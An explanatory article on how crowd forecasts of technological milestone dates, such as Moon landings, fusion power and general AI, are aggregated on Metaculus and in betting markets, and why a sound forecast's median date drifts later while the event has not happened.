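# Calibration and Later-Date Drift in Crowd Forecasts of Technological Milestones

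## What a crowd forecast of a date is

A crowd forecast of a date is an estimate, pooled from many people, of when something will happen. Forecasting websites, betting markets and survey organisations collect such estimates for events like the first crewed landing on Mars or the first commercial fusion plant. For each event they publish a single date, which changes as forecasters join, leave or revise their answers. Journalists and analysts quote these dates much as they quote economic statistics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported that the Metaculus forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Each figure is one point on a curve of probability over time, and the rest of the curve often matters more to a reader.

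### The curve and the median date

A date question asks forecasters when an event will happen, and they answer with a probability distribution over dates. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has had a question open since August 2021 on when NASA will next land astronauts on the Moon. Each forecaster spreads a total of 100% over the calendar by drawing a curve that is higher where a landing seems more likely. Metaculus lets a forecaster build this curve from up to five bell-shaped curves, each with its own weight. Someone who thinks that NASA's present landers will either work by 2028 or fail and delay the landing by another decade can therefore draw two peaks. Metaculus then combines all the forecasters' curves into a "community prediction" that gives recent forecasts more weight.

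In mid-2025, the merged forecast of 97 people on Metaculus' *When will NASA next land astronauts on the Moon?* (2021) had a median date of 19 June 2029. The median is the date by which the forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening. It is not a prediction that NASA will land in June 2029, since the crowd thought a later landing as likely as an earlier one. The forecast gave the landing a 25% chance of happening by 27 November 2027 (the lower quartile) and a 75% chance by August 2031 (the upper quartile), so half of the probability lay in a period of a little under four years.

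The interquartile range is skewed toward later dates, with about 19 months between the lower quartile and the median and about 26 between the median and the upper quartile. Forecasts of this kind are usually skewed this way because a landing cannot happen before today but could be delayed indefinitely.

The date range of the Moon question runs to the end of 2039, and the crowd put a 3.6% probability outside it. Forecasters could do this because the question has what Metaculus calls an open upper bound. With a closed bound, they would have to treat a landing by the end of 2039 as certain. The 3.6% covers a landing in 2041, a landing in 2090 and no landing ever, and the forecast doesn't show how likely each is.

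A remainder this small does little harm, but it can be much larger. In December 2024, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* put 30.3% of its probability after 2100, where the question's range ends. Its median was May 2078, but its upper quartile could only be given as "after 2100". By late 2025, even the median was past the end of the range on *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (2022), by the Metaculus user Kostas, and the page showed the crowd's estimate as later than January 2050. A question can also resolve past its range. Metaculus resolved a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly as "later than 29 March 2022", the upper bound, because no booster had flown by then.

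A forecast question can separate "late" from "never", but it needs a rule for deciding that the milestone will never happen. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, offers both answers in *When will Starship land on Mars?* One snapshot had 16% on "Later than 2032" and 19% on "Never", and "Never" wins if SpaceX announces that it has cancelled the programme. Few milestones have a single owner who could make such an announcement.

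### "When will it happen?" and "Will it happen by 2030?"

Many forecasting questions ask for a yes or a no by a deadline, such as whether NASA will land astronauts on the Moon by the end of 2028. A full date forecast already gives a probability for any such question. This threshold probability is the total probability that the curve places before the deadline. Metaculus can also show the forecast as a rising curve instead of a humped one, and the height of the rising curve at any date is the threshold probability for that date. The table gives the threshold probabilities for six yes-or-no questions, calculated from the mid-2025 Moon forecast.

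| Will NASA land astronauts on the Moon by… | Threshold probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2027? | 25% | lower quartile |
| 31 December 2028? | about 43% | straight line between lower quartile and median |
| 19 June 2029? | 50% | median date |
| 31 December 2030? | about 68% | straight line between median and upper quartile |
| August 2031? | 75% | upper quartile |
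| 31 December 2039? | 96.4% | 100% less the 3.6% beyond the range |

The two rounded figures are approximate because the real curve bends between the published points. Subtracting the cumulative probability at the start of a period from the one at its end gives the chance that the event happens in that period, which is about 25% for a landing in 2029 or 2030.

A single yes-or-no forecast does not determine the whole curve. A 43% chance by the end of 2028 fits a median date of 2029, but it also fits a median of 2045 if the forecaster thinks that NASA will either succeed soon or give up for a long while. Recovering the curve takes a series of yes-or-no questions with different deadlines, and the forecasts may be inconsistent. The page for Manifold's *Will we get fusion reactors before 2031?* lists sister markets for every year from 2025 to 2041. In a 2025 snapshot, the chance of fusion reactors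 before 2040 stood at 71% and the chance before 2041 at 70%, which is impossible, because anything that happens before 2040 also happens before 2041. The markets for "before 2029" and "before 2030" both stood at 20%, which implies no chance of fusion reactors arriving in 2029 itself, although nearby markets imply a 10% chance for 2027 and 7% for 2030. Small errors like these are to be expected when different people trade each market on different days. A single curve rules out a drop like the one between 2040 and 2041, because its cumulative probability can never fall.

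People also answer the two forms differently, even when the forms are logically equivalent. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and split them at random into two halves. One half estimated the probability of a milestone by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 34 years away in the fixed-year wording and 17 in the fixed-probability wording. The fixed-year wording had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

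The 2025 survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used the same two wordings to ask AI researchers and members of the public when an AI system would have experiences of its own, and found no significant difference between the wordings. It covers only one, unusual event, while Grace and colleagues found the gap over many milestones and three surveys, so their result deserves more weight. A date from a "when" question and a probability from a "by 2030" question may therefore disagree only because of the wording, and the gap can be large.

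### Milestones

A milestone is an event with no scheduled time, which happens when somebody achieves it, if anybody does. An election is different because its date is known, so only the winner is uncertain and every forecast falls due on the same day. An official target does not give a milestone a fixed date. In 2020, NASA planned to land people on the Moon in 2024 with its Artemis III mission, according to Particle's *When will we get back to the Moon*. The landing has since moved to Artemis IV, tentatively planned for 2028. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, promised a return before the end of 2028, but Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people would call the date unrealistic. Two private companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, still have to supply the landers. For a forecaster, the target is one piece of evidence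 about the date, and past targets suggest it is likely to be too early.

Forecasts of milestones are harder to judge than forecasts of elections, partly because they may not fall due for decades. Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016) opened at the end of 2016. Eight years later its 248 forecasters had a median date in October 2040, with quartiles in 2033 and 2053, and the question may stay open until 2100. Until a plant opens, all anyone learns about the outcome is that it hasn't happened yet. If there is still no plant in 2035, that will be consistent with both a median of 2040 and a median of 2070, though one of them may be badly wrong.

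It can also be hard to tell whether a technical milestone has been reached. Officials declare the result of an election, but a milestone is judged against criteria written years earlier. When Mati_Roy's *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (2020), a Metaculus question with 138 forecasters, ended on 16 December 2022, the crowd's date was 21 March 2024. Three days earlier, the US government had announced that a laser experiment in California had achieved ignition, meaning that the fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", a label it then used for both unclear facts and unclear wording. It added a separate verdict, "Annulled", for faulty questions in April 2023. Metaculus scores neither kind, so the question added nothing to the record of how good such forecasts are, despite the laser result.

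Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about seventy of every hundred events given a 70% chance occur. When forecasts of dates are calibrated, about a quarter of the events happen before their forecasts' lower quartiles, half before the medians and three quarters before the upper quartiles.

The date of one Moon landing cannot confirm or refute the Moon forecast. A landing in 2033 would come after the forecast's upper quartile, but so would one in four outcomes if the forecasts were calibrated. Calibration can be judged only over many questions, and most milestone questions are still open.

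### Where crowd dates come from

Open platforms, of which Metaculus has the longest record, let anyone with an account forecast. People state their probabilities directly and can revise or withdraw them until the question closes. Their main reward is a public record of accuracy, though some tournaments pay prizes. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest. Because anyone can join, the forecasters are self-selected and change from month to month. 80,000 Hours suspects that those on the general-AI question are unusually interested in AI.

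Markets produce forecasts through prices, so traders don't have to state a probability. According to Manifold's help page, a share in a yes-or-no question pays one unit of play money if the answer is yes, so a price of 0.27 implies a chance of about 27%. Traders who think the chance is higher buy shares, which raises the price. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, offer similar contracts for real money. A trader's influence depends on the size of the stake, so one confident bettor can outweigh many cautious ones. These markets usually cover deadlines or single years, so a reader has to work out a median date from several prices, which may contradict each other like those in the fusion ladder.

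A fixed panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from computing, economics, industry and policy, planned to run for at least three years. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. It ties part of the pay to accuracy.

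Because a panel's membership holds steady, a change in its answers is more likely to reflect a change of mind. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning a panel repeatedly may help to tell real updating from noise. In spring 2026, for example, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would matter by 2040 and compared their answers with those they had given nine months earlier. The experts' average had risen by 0.20 on a ten-level scale. On an open platform, the forecast can shift by a similar amount just because new people have joined.

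Panels are surveyed in waves, so their dates can be months old, and the form of the question also matters. In the same spring wave, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about general AI in two steps. They first gave the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave a year, assuming that this happens, and the median was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The 2050 median therefore leaves out the 20% chance that such agreement comes later or never, which a Metaculus median includes. Overall, the panel's answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. The date with even odds is around 2057 or 2058, if one scales the panel's conditional probabilities by 80% and interpolates linearly between 2050 and 2065. Comparing 2050 directly with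 a Metaculus median makes the panel's forecast look several years earlier than it is.

In December 2024, the median date on the Moon question was 8 February 2029, with 89 forecasters. By mid-2025, with 97, it had moved to 19 June 2029, even though the share of probability beyond 2039 had fallen from 6.2% to 3.6%. No landing had taken place in between, and nobody had expected one. Using such a date requires knowing how Metaculus combined 97 curves into one, and whether a slip of four months in about half a year reflects sound reasoning, bias or a change in who was forecasting. Both are needed to decide when a crowd date should be published as an indicator, meaning a number that appears regularly, under a fixed method, for people to act on without examining how it was made.

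## How many forecasts become one date

Metaculus combines its forecasters' curves into one date. It keeps the latest forecast of everyone who has not withdrawn, ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives each a weight that rises with its rank. It then takes the weighted average of the curves and shows the median date of the result on the question's page. Both the averaging and the weighting can move that date by years.

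### Averaging curves instead of dates

A forecaster draws bell-shaped curves on the screen, and Metaculus stores the answer as 201 probabilities. Each is the chance that the event happens before one of the points spread across the question's range of dates. To combine the forecasts, Metaculus takes a weighted average of everybody's probabilities at each point. Statisticians call this vertical averaging because, on a graph, it averages the heights of the rising curves that these probabilities form. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus instead takes a weighted median, the probability with half of the total weight on either side.

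The crowd's date can be far from the median of the individual forecasters' median dates. For example, three invented forecasters with equal weights answer at the start of 2027. Ana expects an early success and spreads her probability evenly from 2027 through 2030. Ben has little idea and spreads his evenly from 2027 through 2046. Carla gives the present programme a 40% chance of succeeding in 2028 or 2029 and spreads the other 60% evenly from 2050 through 2069.

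| Chance that the event happens… | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 2030 | 75% | 15% | 40% | 43% |
| before 2031 | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| before 2037 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 63% |
| Median date | start of 2029 | start of 2037 | spring 2053 | September 2030 |

The middle of the three median dates is the start of 2037. The averaged curve reaches 50% more than six years earlier because it includes Carla's 40% chance of an early success, which is not apparent from her median date of 2053. Averaging the three dates (horizontal averaging) would give the autumn of 2039. Vertical averaging is well justified here because the averaged curve is the one to believe if one of the three forecasters is right and nobody can tell which. But it makes the quartiles hard to interpret, since a wide gap between them may mean that every forecaster is unsure or that the crowd has split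 into confident camps.

The difference between averages and medians also creates contradictions between questions. Asked only whether the event will happen before 2031, Ana, Ben and Carla would answer 100%, 20% and 40%, and Metaculus would show the median, 40%. Their date question implies 53%, the average, even though their beliefs are the same. This gap is in addition to the wording effect that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers.

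Metaculus also has to choose which point of the merged curve to show as its headline. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* criticises the use of the median. In its example, a 2022 question on monkeypox infections, the median was about 248,000 but the mean of the same curve was about 1.7 million, and the post's author thought that a planner should care about the mean. The objection is weaker for dates, as the author accepted in the discussion below the post. A date curve with an open upper bound has no calculable mean, because the probability beyond the range has no dates attached. The post also points out that the site prompts forecasters for a median and two quartiles, so they probably give little thought to the tails. This applies to dates too, so the threshold probability for a very early or very late deadline deserves less trust than the middle of the curve.

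### The newest forecasts hold most of the weight

The oldest standing forecast has rank 1, and the newest of N forecasts has rank N. A forecast of rank n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, which grows more slowly than e^n. In a crowd of 1,800, the newest forecast (√n = 42.4) counts about 250,000 times as much as the one in the middle of the ranking (√n = 30).

| Newest forecasts, out of 1,800 | Share of the crowd | Share of the weight |
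|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 42 | 2.3% | 40% |
| 85 | 4.7% | 65% |
| 250 | 14% | 96% |

In a crowd of N forecasters, the newest 2√N forecasts hold roughly two thirds of the weight. For 1,800 forecasters that is 85 people, so a headline that gives the view of "1,800 forecasters" mostly reflects the 85 who forecast most recently. The same rule gives 20 people in a crowd of 100 and 200 in a crowd of 10,000.

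Metaculus calls its community prediction time-weighted, but *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post by a Metaculus employee, explains that a forecast's weight depends on its place in the order of forecasts, not on when it was made. How fast the date responds to news therefore depends on how often people forecast. If five different people a day revise their forecasts on the question with 1,800 forecasters, 85 have done so after 17 days, and by then the date can reflect a piece of news. At two people a week, this takes about ten months. If nobody forecasts for two years, the weights do not change.

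The rule also makes the date sensitive to who forecast most recently. Suppose 1,715 forecasters think the event has a 30% chance of happening by 2035, and a news story then draws in 85 enthusiasts who say 60%. With equal weights, the crowd's threshold probability would be 31%. With Metaculus's weights it is 49%, and it will fall again as the earlier forecasters return and forecast again. Such a swing looks like a change of opinion, although 95% of the crowd still holds its original view.

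The newest forecasters have even more influence in small crowds. On the Moon question, which had 97 forecasters in mid-2025, the newest 20 held about 70% of the weight and the newest one held 5.5%. Based on linear interpolation between the published quartiles, two newcomers who ruled out a landing before 2030 could have pushed the median date back by about six months. The median actually slipped by four months, and the crowd had grown by eight people. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus community prediction* measured such influence by recomputing the prediction without each user in turn. A cruder check that needs less data is to compare the community prediction with an equal-weight version, which Metaculus's downloadable files can include. A large gap between the two means that the latest forecasters differ from everybody else.

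### Who is in the crowd on a given day

In an example from Metaculus, Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question, and the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%, though Alex and Cedar have not changed their forecasts. The withdrawal does not change earlier points in the published history. Forecasters who use the site's programming interface can also set an end time, at which Metaculus automatically withdraws their forecast.

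A forecaster who still believes an old forecast can reaffirm it, which resubmits it unchanged and makes it the newest in the ranking. This is useful on a yes-or-no question, where silence might mean either continued agreement or lost interest. It is risky on a date question, because an old curve may have become wrong simply because time has passed, and reaffirming gives it the highest weight. Metaculus also offers alerts that prompt people to return, either at regular intervals or when the community prediction shifts. Alerts about shifts bring people back just after the prediction has moved, and any forecasts they submit then carry the most weight.

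The site hides the aggregate at first, so only the earliest forecasters answer without being able to see it. After that, everyone sees the crowd's date before forecasting unless they have switched it off. On a question that has been open for five years, almost every forecast with any weight comes from someone who could have seen the crowd's earlier date. Counting the forecasts therefore overstates how much independent judgment they contain.

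Automated forecasters, or bots, do not count by default. Metaculus marks the sidebar with "Include Bots" when an aggregate contains them.

### Tests of the weighting cover yes-or-no questions

Researchers have tested recency weighting mainly with the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

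Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared ways of pooling on 899 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The three simplest methods gave these Brier scores:

| Pooling method | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Averaging log-odds gives a forecast of 1% much more influence than a forecast of 10%. On these questions, weighting recent forecasts more heavily mattered more than the choice of averaging method. It improved every method by at least 0.013, while the best and worst methods with equal weights differed by only 0.008.

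Scores improved further when Sevilla "extremized" the pooled forecast, pushing it away from 50% on the grounds that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. With the size of the push fitted to the data, the recency-weighted mean of the log-odds scored 0.111. Pushing away from 36%, the share of these questions that had resolved "yes", brought the score to 0.106, though a forecaster at the time would not have known that share. Extremizing every threshold probability on a date curve away from 50% pulls the quartiles inward but leaves the median date unchanged.

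Metaculus once ran a more elaborate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result. The site retired it in November 2024, and its advantage over the community prediction had been small. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction (lower is better). *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 against 0.127 over all questions. In Metaculus's review of AI questions, the Metaculus Prediction had a larger advantage on yes-or-no questions, scoring 0.182 to the community's 0.207. It did worse than the community on questions about numbers and dates, scoring 0.103 to 0.096 on a measure where lower is also better.

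Dropping the weaker forecasters did not help either. For each yes-or-no question, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* rebuilt the community prediction from only the 5 to 30 people with the best records. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these small groups did worse on average than the whole crowd. The author suspects this is partly because the crowd's forecasts are more up to date. Ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon may beat 200 ordinary ones that day but lose to them over two years, because some of the 200 keep updating their forecasts.

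A fixed weighting formula discounts old forecasts whether or not anything has happened since. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) instead bases the weights on when the crowd's views appear to have changed. For every past moment, the method sorts the forecasts made before and after it into five bins, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and uses the counts to calculate the probability that the crowd's views changed then. A forecast's weight is the probability that the most recent change came before it. Forecasts made before a clear break therefore count for almost nothing, and if there is no clear break, the weights fade gradually with age. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a probable break in August 2017, when his campaign handed documents to a Senate committee investigating Russian interference.

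Across 650 Metaculus questions, the Kairosis median scored 0.137 and the unweighted median scored 0.143, where lower is better. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts also scored 0.143. An exponential fade with a memory of about ten forecasts scored 0.151, so too short a memory was worse than no weighting. Hassoun and colleagues did not test Metaculus's own weights, whose memory lengthens as the crowd grows. Their data did not identify individuals, so a person who revised five times counted five times.

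None of this evidence covers date curves. Sevilla used only yes-or-no questions. Hassoun and colleagues also tested their method on more than 200 numerical questions, but they used a single value from each forecaster rather than a curve, and the gain was smaller and less certain. The results may also not transfer to date questions. Late forecasts on a yes-or-no question have a clear advantage because evidence accumulates as the deadline nears, but on a question that may stay open until 2100, someone who forecast last week may not know much more than someone who forecast last year. Metaculus's weights for date questions may still be right, but the published tests don't show it.

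### Probability on dates already past

A stale forecast is one that the aggregate still counts although its author has not revisited it as time passed or news arrived. On a yes-or-no question, a stale forecast is an old opinion, but on a date question it can also leave probability on dates that have since passed, when the milestone can no longer happen.

Suppose that Dora answers a date question at the start of 2025 and spreads her probability evenly over the twenty years to the end of 2044, so that her median date is the start of 2035. By the start of 2029 the event has not happened and she has not updated her forecast, which still assigns a 20% chance to 2025 to 2028. Correcting this means removing those four years and scaling the remaining 80% up to 100%. Her probability is then spread evenly over the sixteen years from 2029 to 2044, and her median date is the start of 2037, so the uncorrected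 median was two years too early.

The same operation works on any curve. If F(t) is the chance that the curve gives to the event happening before date t, and P is the part of it that lies before today, the corrected chance is

(F(t) − P) / (1 − P).

Setting this to one half gives the corrected median, which is the date when the old curve reaches 50% + P/2. For Dora, P is 20%, so her corrected median is the start of 2037, when her old curve reaches 60%.

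In a crowd, the error is smaller when stale forecasts carry less weight. Suppose that at the start of 2029, forecasters like Dora hold 40% of the weight, and the other 60% belongs to people who have just spread their probability evenly over 2029 to 2048. The merged curve has 8% of its probability in the past, and its median date is late May 2037. Reading the curve at 54% instead gives mid-March 2038, almost ten months later.

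Someone with access to the individual curves could correct each one before averaging, which would give early February 2038. The two answers differ because cutting the merged curve also reduces the weight of the stale group, who had expected the event sooner, from 40% to about 35%. That reduction is defensible, since the quiet years are some evidence against their view, and cutting the merged curve requires only the published curve.

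Readers can check for this problem by looking up the height of the cumulative curve at today's date. It will rarely be exactly zero, even if every forecast is up to date, because Metaculus requires each of the 201 numbers to exceed the one before by at least 0.00005. If a quarter of the question's range has passed, every forecaster has to leave at least 0.25% on past dates. Several per cent means that stale forecasts are making the median date earlier. This effect should be small on busy questions, because rank weighting soon gives old forecasts very little weight. The risk is greatest on neglected questions, where even the newest forecasts may be years old.

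Cutting and rescaling a forecast accounts only for the fact that the event hasn't happened yet, but other news can also make the forecast stale. A curve drawn before NASA moved its Moon landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV still reflects the old plan after rescaling, and only its author can update it. Determining whether forecasters in general revise too slowly requires tests over many questions.

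### Reading a date from market prices

Betting markets stop assigning probability to dates that have passed. When a year ends without the milestone, the contract for that deadline pays out as "no" and closes. Traders can also reprice the remaining contracts at any moment, and each trade replaces the old price completely. But deriving a date from these prices is difficult.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a market sells contracts that pay 100 cents if a milestone happens before a given year. The prices are 8 cents for 2028, 20 for 2030, 34 for 2032, 52 for 2035 and 71 for 2040. Read as percentages, these prices are five points on a cumulative probability curve. The curve gives an 18% chance to 2032 to 2034, for example, and leaves 29% for 2040 onwards or never. The median falls between the 2032 and 2035 points, and a straight line between them puts it at the start of September 2034. A cumulative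 curve can't fall, so if a later contract is cheaper than an earlier one, as with Manifold's fusion markets for 2040 and 2041, replacing both prices with their average corrects the curve.

Each rung has two prices, the highest that a buyer offers and the lowest that a seller accepts. If these are 48 and 56 cents for "before 2035", the median date could be anywhere from March 2034 to June 2035, even if all the traders agree. Thinly traded contracts often have price gaps this large or larger.

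Price limits and fees distort the ends of the curve. Some ladders have a separate contract for each year. If the lowest possible price is 1 cent, contracts for twenty remote years cost at least 20 cents in total, even if traders think the event is almost impossible in any of them. Fees have a similar effect. Someone who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 3 cents has nothing to gain from selling it if the trade costs 2 cents.

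For distant milestones, the worst distortion comes from locked-up money. Suppose "before 2037" trades at 10 cents while a well-informed trader puts the chance at 3%. The trader can bet on "no" for 90 cents and expect to get back 97 cents on average after ten years, a return of about 0.75% a year. In a savings account at 4%, the 90 cents would grow to 133 cents. At that interest rate, the bet is worthwhile only if "yes" trades above 34 cents, so a ten-year contract can stay badly overpriced without giving traders a financial reason to correct it. The trader may be able to sell early if others come to agree, but cannot count on it.

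Exchanges can narrow the gap by paying interest on the stakes they hold. On exchanges that don't, the contracts with the latest dates are the least reliable, and the median for a milestone decades away depends on those contracts. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters stake no money, but scoring them on very long questions is difficult.

### AI forecasters that update every day

A bot can update its probability curve every morning, and bots' forecasts have recently become good. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional human forecasters still beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one bot placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, and by May 2026 the best bots were close to the accuracy of the community prediction. The most successful bot makers in the autumn 2025 tournament spent about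 $1.40 per question, so a daily forecast on one date question would cost around $500 a year.

These results come from questions that resolve within months and ask for a yes or no, a number or a choice between options. They are weak evidence of accuracy on a curve that stretches over decades, where neither bots nor people have much of a record. Daily updating also introduces errors. Bot makers report that their programs sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast, which on a date question would put almost all the probability in the past. A language model's knowledge also goes out of date once its training ends, and web searches only partly make up for this. A bot that runs every morning on a two-year-old model bases each new forecast partly on old knowledge, and the date may jump when its maker switches to a newer model.

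*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the crowd's prediction had moved more in total, with a correlation of 0.262 between movement and Brier score. Hard questions probably cause both the movement and the poor scores, so the correlation doesn't show that updating makes forecasts worse. But it is a reason not to assume that a date that changes every day is more accurate than one that changes every month.

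The ranking rule creates the most serious problem. If 85 bots joined a question with 1,800 human forecasters and updated daily, their forecasts would stay the newest and hold about 64% of the weight for as long as the bots kept running. Most of the bots would also depend on the same few models. Of 39 bot makers who answered a survey in autumn 2025, 34 used a leading model of the time. If those models all misjudge the pace of fusion research in the same way, for example, averaging 85 bots would not remove the error.

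Metaculus's default of leaving bots out is therefore sensible for date questions, at least under the present weights. Correcting for elapsed time needs no AI, since a short script can remove past dates from the human forecasters' curve and rescale the rest every night. Bots would be more useful as a separate forecast. If their date suddenly moves away from the human crowd's, there may have been news that the human forecasters have not yet updated on.

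## Why a sound date forecast moves later while nothing happens

Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and forecasters estimate the chance that at least one roll shows a zero. Before the first roll the chance is 65%, because the chance of ten rolls without a zero is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the first roll shows some other number, nine rolls remain and the chance is 61%. As long as no zero appears, a correct forecast falls after each roll, through 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19% and 10% to 0% after the last.

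A reader gave this example in a comment on the post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*. The post discussed the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that a Metaculus forecast about a war had dropped almost every day. Alexander argued that if a share price did that, traders would start betting on the next fall, and their bets would end the pattern. With the die, betting on the next fall earns nothing on average, because it wins a little nine times out of ten and loses a lot one time in ten, when a zero sends the forecast to 100%. On the first day, a 90% chance of a 3.9-point fall cancels a 10% chance of a 35-point rise.

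We can also ask when the die will first show a zero. The median date is always that of the seventh roll from now, because that is the first roll by which the chance of a zero passes 50%. After three days without a zero, the median date is three days later.

### The rule for the new median

Two functions describe how a date forecast changes while the event has not happened. The survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that the event has not happened by time t, where F is the cumulative probability curve. The hazard λ(t) = f(t)/S(t) is the chance per unit of time that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, where f is the humped probability density curve.

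Suppose that t years pass and the event has not happened. The probability that remains is S(t), and the new median m is the date that cuts it in half:

S(m) = S(t) / 2

This is the previous section's correction for stale forecasts, written in terms of survival. The shift it produces is the expected drift, which follows only from the old forecast and the fact that the event has not happened yet. When the old median date arrives without the event, S(t) is one half and S(m) is one quarter, so the new median is the old upper quartile. For example, the mid-2025 Moon forecast has a median of June 2029 and an upper quartile of August 2031. If June 2029 arrives with no landing and no other news, the median should by then have moved to August 2031.

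The rule also gives the speed of the drift at any moment. Differentiating both sides gives f(m) × dm/dt = f(t)/2, and dividing by S(m) = S(t)/2 turns this into

dm/dt = λ(t) / λ(m)

For each year that passes without the event, the median date moves later by a number of years equal to today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median date. The hazard is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is the same this year as in the median year, the median moves one year later per year. If the event can't happen this year, the median should not move.

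Passing time accounts for little of the four-month slip in the Moon question's median. No landing was expected so soon, so the hazard was close to zero. Even if the crowd had given a landing a 1% chance in that half-year, the median should have slipped by only about two weeks. The rest of the slip came from news, forecasters who changed their minds, or newcomers.

### How fast the median should move

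Three forecasts made at the start of 2027 can share a median date of 2037 and still age very differently.

The first forecast spreads its probability evenly over the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. Each year that passes without the event moves the median half a year later, so the median wait shrinks by only half a year. The median of Dora's corrected forecast in the previous section moved at the same rate.

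The second has a constant hazard k, so S(t) = e^(−kt). A median ten years away needs a hazard of 6.9% a year. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that this curve is memoryless: the remaining wait does not depend on the time already spent waiting, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. Each year that passes without the milestone moves the median a full year later, so it stays ten years away.

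The third has a heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than under any constant hazard. Its survival function is S(t) = 10/(10 + t). The chance that the event has not happened halves in the first ten years but takes another 20 to halve again. For each year that passes without the event, the median date moves two years later, so the median wait grows by one year.

| Start of | Even over 20 years | Constant hazard | Heavy tail |
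|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 |
| 2032, still pending | mid-2039 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 2037, still pending | 2042 | 2047 | 2057 |

A reader who sees only the headline date of 2037 cannot tell whether a move to 2047 over the next ten years would be too much drift, too little or the right amount, because that depends on the whole probability curve.

Real forecasts rarely match one of these shapes throughout. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but a tenth of its probability lies after 2050. It gives a 28% chance before January 2029, 35% in the following US presidential term, 13% in the term after that and 24% later still. If January 2029 arrives without such a system, the median moves to early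 2033, where the old curve reaches 64%. If January 2033 also passes, the median moves to the early 2040s. Both shifts follow from the 2026 curve, although a median that went from 2030 to 2033 to about 2041 would look as if the forecaster kept changing his mind.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI as 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Under a constant hazard, the median would have moved about two years later in that time. Either Kokotajlo had thought advanced AI was very unlikely to arrive in 2023 or 2024, or signs of faster progress cancelled the expected drift. The medians alone are not enough to tell which.

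### What forecasters learn from "not yet"

Heavy tails arise when forecasters don't know how hard a milestone is. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of being reached each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The median is a little over ten years away. Now suppose ten years pass without success, which had an 11% chance of happening if the milestone is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. The probability that the milestone is easy drops from 50% to about 11%, and the median is now 58 years away. The forecast date has moved 57 years later in ten years, although the hazard under each hypothesis never changed. Ord makes the general point that this kind of change is in the observer rather than the thing observed.

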